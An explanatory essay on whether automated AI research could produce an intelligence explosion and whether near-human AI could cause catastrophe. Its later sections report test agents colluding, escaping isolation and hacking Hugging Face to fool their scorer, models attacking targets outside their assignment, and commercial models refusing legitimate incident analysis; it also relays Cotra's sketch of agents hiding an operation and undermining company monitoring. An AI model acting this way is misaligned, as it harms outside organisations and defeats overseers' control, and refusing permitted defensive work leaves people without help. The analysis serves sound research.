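Suppose an AI system starts with a score of 2 on some scale, and every three months the latest system builds a successor whose score is the square of its own. The score is 65,536 after one year and has 78 digits after two. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the score is finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then.

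To reach infinity, the system would need to complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time. In Solomonoff's example, the waits halve each time and add up to four years, so the system would reach infinity even if it gained only one point each round. Waits of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the system would never reach infinity, however much it gained in each round.

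Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that gives it instructions and tools, take only seconds. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the other parts also improve.

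He suggests an explosion could go through several phases. Progress starts exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some limit.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but not a fast takeoff. If software doubled in every round and each round took a minimum time of one month, it would still improve about 4,000-fold in a year. At that rate, it would use up the 12 orders of magnitude of improvement that Forethought roughly estimates are possible in a little over three years.

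### Too many researchers at once

Adding researchers may also stop helping at some point. The standard model assumes that doubling their number speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

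Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, sees two such limits in AI research. The first is that experiments involve long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more chains at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can make each chain finish sooner. The second is that researchers have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find, and they duplicate effort when two teams independently discover the same algorithm.

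A company couldn't avoid these limits by trying every possible model at once, even with an enormous number of chips. A model with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions if each parameter were a single bit. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all using today's technology.

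Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. If present methods can keep only a million AI researchers usefully busy, a company able to run 20 million would gain nothing from the other 19 million until the methods improved. If the methods improved at least as fast as the number of researchers grew, the standard model's prediction would still hold. If they improved more slowly, but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion would still happen but take longer. If they improved only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation would speed up progress but not keep accelerating it.

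AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. Developers could try to make the copies more varied. Each copy could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without a larger workforce.

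Hardly anyone has measured this limit. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so historical data may not be much use for measuring the limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but says the usual evidence isn't enough to predict when.

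### Slower loops through chips

If software progress stalls, AI could continue to improve through better chips and more of them. An intelligence explosion could therefore involve software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself.

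| Loop | What AI would do | Chance that the loop is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | find better algorithms and training methods | about 50% |
| Chip technology | design better chips and better ways to make them | about 65% |
| Chip production | build and run more chip factories | about 80% |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but there are reasons to expect the chip loops to be stronger. In the figures Thorstad used, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, or about five doublings of transistor counts for each doubling of effort. Central estimates for AI software are between one and two. This comparison overstates the advantage of chips, because the measure of effort includes spending on equipment as well as labour, and more transistors don't always mean proportionally more useful computing.

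Another advantage of chip production is that factories could keep multiplying without new ideas, as long as AI and robots could do the work and there was enough energy and material. This is because, as Trammell points out, a company that doubles everything it uses to make a physical product can at least double its output, whereas a second copy of a blueprint is worthless.

More chips would also help with the shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments have to be as large as the largest training runs, and those runs stopped growing, the number of experiments could double about every seven months at that rate. Part of this loop already exists, because better AI brings in revenue that companies spend on chips.

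Even a little automation in the other loops may make a difference. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Ord's argument about generation times also applies here, so six years is at best a guide to when growth might become extremely fast.

Delays are much longer for chips than for software, although Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps design chips and might later speed up production with robots. Chip technology also has a physical limit. Forethought used Landauer's limit to estimate that this is about six orders of magnitude above today's chips.

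Even slow rounds could add up. Suppose each round of chip improvement took three years and gave ten times as much computing for the same money. After nine years, the same money would buy 1,000 times as much computing, compared with about 38 times at the historical rate of 1.5-fold a year. This would not be a fast takeoff, but it could restart software research that had stalled for lack of computing to run experiments.

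## Has the loop started?

AI does a large share of the research work at leading AI companies, and there is fairly good evidence that it has sped up progress at one of them. There is much less evidence that this acceleration could sustain itself. News reports often mix up these three claims, partly because people use "recursive self-improvement" for all of them.

AI could write all of a company's code without speeding up progress if researchers there spend most of their time waiting for experiments. AI could also double the pace of progress once, as a good new tool might, and never speed it up again. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without extra staff or chips.

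### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that its records attribute to Claude. The records have gaps, and ordinary programs generated some of the other lines, so people wrote less than the remaining 20%. But counting lines treats code for a routine tool the same as code for a decisive experiment.

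*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a broader measure that Anthropic introduced in September. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90%, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

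Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for such ratings. The steep rise may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a small improvement could have moved them all above it.

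OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures how much OpenAI uses AI, and the share may have been tiny at the start.

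All these figures are self-reported, and they don't show which parts of research AI is good at. Tests can measure that more directly. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the program is at the start, so AI may not be able to speed up real training runs by anywhere near 52 times.

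Claude agents have also done well on a more open-ended project, finding ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

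AI is less reliable at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models to suggest a next step without seeing what happened later. Another copy of Claude, which knew what happened later, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be rated better about 42% of the time.

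*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in an independent test. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, but the outcome fits Anthropic's view that its models are much better at carrying out research than at choosing its direction. *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (Ramez Naam, 2026) also points out that OpenAI's models have shown little improvement on the company's tests based on real research tasks.

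### Has AI made progress faster?

Even if AI instantly did the 26% of work that Claude leads, research would go only 1.35 times faster unless the other work sped up too. Measuring AI's effect on progress therefore requires different evidence. The figures for Anthropic range from less than 2 to 12.

| Measure | Increase | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | second quarter of 2026 with 2024 |
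| Staff estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times | work with Mythos Preview and work without AI |
| Staff estimates of their own output, October 2026 | about 12 times | work with the newest internal model and work without AI |
| Rise in test scores | 1.9 times | the pace since October 2025 and the pace before |

Only the last row measures the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says the figure for code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they didn't speed up the development of the next model by four years.

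People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by the nonprofit METR, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also pointed out that research could accelerate substantially long before AI automated all of it.

The test scores come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to information about training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered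 anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score, and Anthropic added its own tests. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Without AI, the scores would have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as before, if that estimate is right.

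This is the best evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

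Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace. Its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7-fold, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's earlier finding is therefore weaker evidence against a doubling than it seemed, although METR's interval still includes values well below 2.

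The acceleration is harder to see across the industry. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its public index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. This may be because public models lag behind internal ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by the old pace, but that the internal ones do not. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own pace without raising the industry's.

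The length of the tasks that AI can complete doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic reports that its best models could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, 90 minutes in March 2025, and 12 hours in March 2026. Task length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Growth in both years was faster than before 2024, when task length doubled every seven months, but these three figures don't show it speeding up further. METR can no longer measure the best models precisely because it has too few tasks longer than 16 hours.

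More companies may soon publish comparable data. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A steady record from several companies would be harder to dismiss than one company's test scores, but it would miss gains from later training and better tools.

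### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

METR's result is not a direct test of self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing. In September, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the loop could sustain itself if they stopped. They multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = return to research × gain in research per point × points gained from software

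If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI software and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return to research, a measure similar to r, equal to 1.

The points are from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The relationship between training compute and test scores suggests that a model gains about 6.5 points each time effective compute multiplies by about 2.7. Tripling software efficiency therefore adds about 7 points. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15, so the index's recent rise of 14 to 16 points a year matches the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimated.

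There is almost no data on how much more research a company gets done for each extra point, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much would be enough to keep progress going at the same pace. With the other two quantities at 1 and 6.5, the answer is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research per point. Suppose a company makes its software three times as efficient and its AI gains 7 points. At about 15% per point, its research effort also roughly triples, which is just enough.

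The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff thought that Mythos Preview, a different model from about the same time, made them 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is about 0.56, well below 1.

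That result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates that AI software improves tenfold a year and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. The table shows the result if either estimate replaces the corresponding assumption in their main calculation.

| Assumptions | Research gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
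| Main calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Software improves tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Labour supplies one-third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

With the faster estimate of software progress, the loop would already sustain itself. But if labour supplies only a third of research effort, the loop is far from self-sustaining, because making people 4 times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a lower figure would also make the loop weaker.

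The 12-fold estimate from October probably doesn't change the conclusion. At 15% per point, a 12-fold gain corresponds to about 16 points, and Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newest internal model is presumably more capable than Opus 4.8, so the average gain per point would still be below 15%.

An average can hide a recent increase, however. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but may become so soon.

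A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. If the loop's strength is 0.56, an improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, then one 0.31 times as large, and so on. Together with the original improvement, these add up to about 2.3 times the original. In this model, the loop could more than double the long-run pace as long as the company kept adding staff and chips. METR's estimate of a doubling is consistent with a loop of this strength.

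Whether the loop gets stronger depends partly on how quickly AI uses up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues list this possible depletion, along with shortages of computing power and data, among the best reasons to doubt a self-sustaining acceleration. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

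### What do researchers and forecasters expect?

People who work on AI disagree more about what will happen once AI does AI research than about whether it will. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits, a startup and other technology companies. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

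Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI gradually gets better at programming and then takes over more of the research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about how soon it would happen and how progress would continue afterwards. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see newer systems, but they may also have joined those companies because they expected rapid progress.

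The sample is not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. They recruited some people for their writing on self-improvement and others through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers find convincing than of how common each view is.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release AI that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep it internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. METR's assessment a year later relied on three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Forecasters who follow only public models may therefore have outdated information.

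Company leaders expect full automation soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert saw a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster saw 8%. Anthropic's doubling covers only one company, but it is a large step toward that threefold speedup for the first year.

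The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is among those who expect the fastest change. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If it doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach a month of full-time work by about May 2027 and a year of work by mid-2028. This assumes that the trend continues far beyond the tasks anyone has tested, and an AI that succeeds at long tasks half the time may still not be able to run a research programme.

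The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The two groups are partly forecasting different events. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The scenario in *AI 2027* requires AI to take over only one field at first, AI research, where results are unusually easy to check. AI could therefore automate AI research by 2028 and still fall short of the institute's definition for years. But if that AI quickly learned to do other jobs too, as *AI 2027* assumes, the dates around 2050 would be far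 too late.

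## Could a system only somewhat above human level cause a catastrophe?

People no more intelligent than their neighbours have started wars that killed tens of millions. An AI system likewise wouldn't have to be far more intelligent than everyone else to do enormous harm. It would need enough ability for the task, access to what the task requires, and a motive, either its own or its user's.

In this section, a system "somewhat above human level" is about as good as a top professional at most work that can be done on a computer, and better at some of it. A catastrophe is an event that causes millions of deaths or a permanent loss of human control over society.

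### Advantages that don't require more intelligence

Suppose a company trains an AI that is as good at breaking into computers as one skilled hacker. If the company has enough chips, it can immediately run 1,000 copies. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting into a given network, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets in. The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things.

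Digital systems also work faster, which largely explained the AI's lead over elite debaters in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Copies of a system can share what they learn. If one copy spends a week working out how a piece of software behaves, it can pass its notes to all the others, whereas each new human employee has to learn the job. Copies don't bargain over pay or credit, although they still need a way to communicate and a reason to cooperate.

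### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, built an argument on these advantages in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He accepts that a superintelligence might do this with brilliant plans and new weapons, but argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could do it too if there were enough of them and they worked together.

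His estimate of their number compares the cost of creating an AI with the cost of running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computing could therefore run the AI for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

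The table updates his inputs. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much computing as the largest model when it was written. The table uses Grok 4 as that baseline.

| Inputs | Operations to train | Operations a second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
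|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2022) | 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| Trend for 2030 | 5 × 10^29 | 10^14 | 160 million |
| Trend for 2030, with copies ten times cheaper to run | 5 × 10^29 | 10^13 | 1.6 billion |

Karnofsky's assumption that running a human-level system takes 100 trillion operations a second has held up fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Matching a person's pace would therefore take between 3 trillion and 170 trillion operations a second.

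If AI reached human level with a training run of today's size, the same computing power could run only 160,000 copies for a year. The less computing power it takes to create such an AI, the fewer copies that computing power can run at first. But companies also own large numbers of chips for serving customers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips for this purpose could do the work of about 7 million people, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the computing power of those chips by an estimate of the human brain's computing power gives the equivalent of only about 100,000 people. A more recent Epoch AI newsletter, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, says the chips companies are now building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

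The estimate of 7 million covers only tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that when Epoch AI tried leading models on its own work, they handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. So companies may soon have enough chips to run Karnofsky's population, before they have an AI that can replace a human professional.

Karnofsky agrees that switching off the computers would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself, especially if the AIs that people turned to for help were on its side. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet attacking our civilisation through the internet. The comparison is useful for thinking about numbers and skill, but people on another planet would have their own food and power stations, while AI systems run on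 chips and electricity that humans supply.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Karnofsky describes a takeover by many AI systems. People could also deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, or society could hand over so much to AI that people gradually lose their influence.

| Route | Ability | Access | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | Enough to supply the skills the user lacks | A model that will help, plus the materials or a vulnerable target | The user's own |
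| Takeover by many systems | Human-level planning, hacking and persuasion, and the ability to coordinate without being caught | Large amounts of computing, then weapons, robots or human allies | A shared goal that conflicts with human control |
| Gradual loss of influence | Good and cheap enough to replace people in most jobs and decisions | Whatever people choose to hand over | No hostile motive, only competition |

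Misuse can require the least capability from the AI. If an attacker can already do nine of ten steps, the AI only has to help with the tenth. Chan and colleagues point out that biology may favour attackers, because a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to make and administer every dose of a vaccine. Even if AI sped up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, the vaccines could arrive too late.

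Chan and colleagues also warn that people could use AI to seize power. Someone who wants to overthrow a government, or stay in office illegally, normally needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, fewer people could refuse. The AI would only have to be about as good as the people it replaced.

The least dramatic route to catastrophe is a gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and it would have less reason if it could rely on taxes from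 AI companies' profits instead.

Competition could cause this even if nobody wants it. If AI makes better and faster business decisions than people, firms that keep people in charge will lose customers to firms that don't. Workers will stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which will make employers more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues think pressure in one area would spread to others, for example when companies use profits from AI to influence politics and public opinion.

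Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's total income stays at 100 while economic activity directed by AI grows from nothing to 900. People are no poorer overall, but they now direct a tenth of the economy instead of all of it, which is relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

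Gradual loss of control doesn't require any single system to be brilliant. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and lists the competence it requires as "variable". But AI would have to be competitive with people at almost everything, including work that today's models do badly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did a third of all work, they would keep a good deal of bargaining power.

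Voters could also insist on a share of the profits while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution might keep people comfortable, but doubt that people would stay in charge as a result.

### Ability does not supply a motive

In this essay, Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", developers keep building AIs that work together to try to overthrow humanity, and considers whether the AIs would succeed. He doesn't argue that AIs would want to do this, but he thinks their ability to do it should worry us anyway, because very few things could end civilisation even if they tried.

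This is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't establish how likely a takeover is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AIs will be able to defeat humanity, and a 2% chance that AIs with that ability would jointly try. The risk is then 1%. If we became certain that AIs will have the ability, the risk would rise only to 2%. If we instead kept that chance at 50% but raised the chance that they would try to 20%, the risk would rise to 10%. So two people who agree about what AI could do may still disagree widely about the danger.

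Bostrom and others argue that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid interference, even if the AI doesn't hate people or enjoy power. A cyberattack in July 2026 provided some evidence about whether real systems behave that way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 July, AI agents broke into part of the internal network of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered any public models or datasets. A few days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had been taking a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), a second company, Modal Labs, said OpenAI's agent had reached it too.

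Ajeya Cotra was one of the outside investigators, who came from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found ways to communicate. In less than a week they left more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tests so that the group could learn something useful.

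The investigators concluded that most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to early reports, the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. In either case, hundreds of AI systems attacked an outside company to get better test results. This suggests that AIs can cooperate harmfully without being hostile to people. It is much weaker evidence that AIs would try to take power, because none of these agents is known to have had that goal.

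The attack also relied more on persistence than on brilliance. *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, an article on the Greek news site Newsbeast, summarises a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The agents repeated work they had already finished, produced a lot of incoherent text, and hid their tracks badly. But they tried thousands of techniques at once and adapted quickly. Hugging Face took three days to detect them and then rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

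The outcome was far from catastrophic. No deaths or injuries were reported, Hugging Face removed the intruders, and they never controlled anything people need to live. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would outnumber the 700 attackers by more than 400,000 to one.

Cotra nevertheless feels that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She describes how agents might go the rest of the way. They would set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, bring later, more capable models into it, then undermine the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work, at a time when governments and armies might depend on its systems. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up the hidden operation within six months.

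Cotra's figure is a personal impression. A commenter on her post listed ways AI might overpower people, such as a sudden robot coup or a biological weapon, and doubted that most would be available within six months. The remaining steps in Cotra's account include everything that requires physical force.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports similar incidents, in which three Anthropic models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The known damage was small, but the incidents make it less likely that the Hugging Face attack was due to something peculiar to OpenAI's models.

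### Cyber tests and laboratory work

*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a simulation, an early version of GPT-6 Astra launched supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks compromise software or services that other organisations rely on.

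An attack in this test requires both the ability and the inclination, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% doesn't show which of the two increased. The test also overstates the risk from the public product, because OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were switched off. And a successful supply-chain attack can do serious damage without being catastrophic. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to disable something like a power grid, and defenders would have to fail to restore it before many people died.

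Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Polls like these could show a large rise in everyday fraud and hacking, but not a growing risk of one rare and very destructive attack.

The main experiment on biology is also fairly reassuring, but it is already dated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The tasks represented the kinds of laboratory work involved in producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

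Those percentages amount to only four or five people in each group. Even if AI had doubled the chance of success, a trial this size would probably have missed it. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. Combined, those results suggest that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times (meaning AI was a hindrance) to 2.62 times.

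Models have improved since mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Even a novice who could do all the laboratory tasks would be far from causing a pandemic, because they would also need a suitable pathogen and a way to release it without getting caught.

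### Can AI do without people?

AI systems have no bodies, and they depend on people to maintain power stations, data centres and chip factories. Karnofsky argues that AIs could still recruit human allies, operate robots remotely, and earn money through research and trading.

His reply makes it plausible that AIs could gain influence, but not that they could soon survive without human workers. If AI killed everyone before robots could run the power stations, it would soon lose its electricity. But it could take control and leave people working, as human conquerors have often done. So for now, AI's dependence on human labour protects us better from being deliberately wiped out than from losing control.

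AI's physical dependence on humans gives no protection from people who misuse AI, because they can do the physical work themselves, and a biological virus needs no electricity once it is spreading. In the gradual route, society's dependence on human work protects people at first, but competition slowly removes that dependence.

### Defenders have AI too

Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

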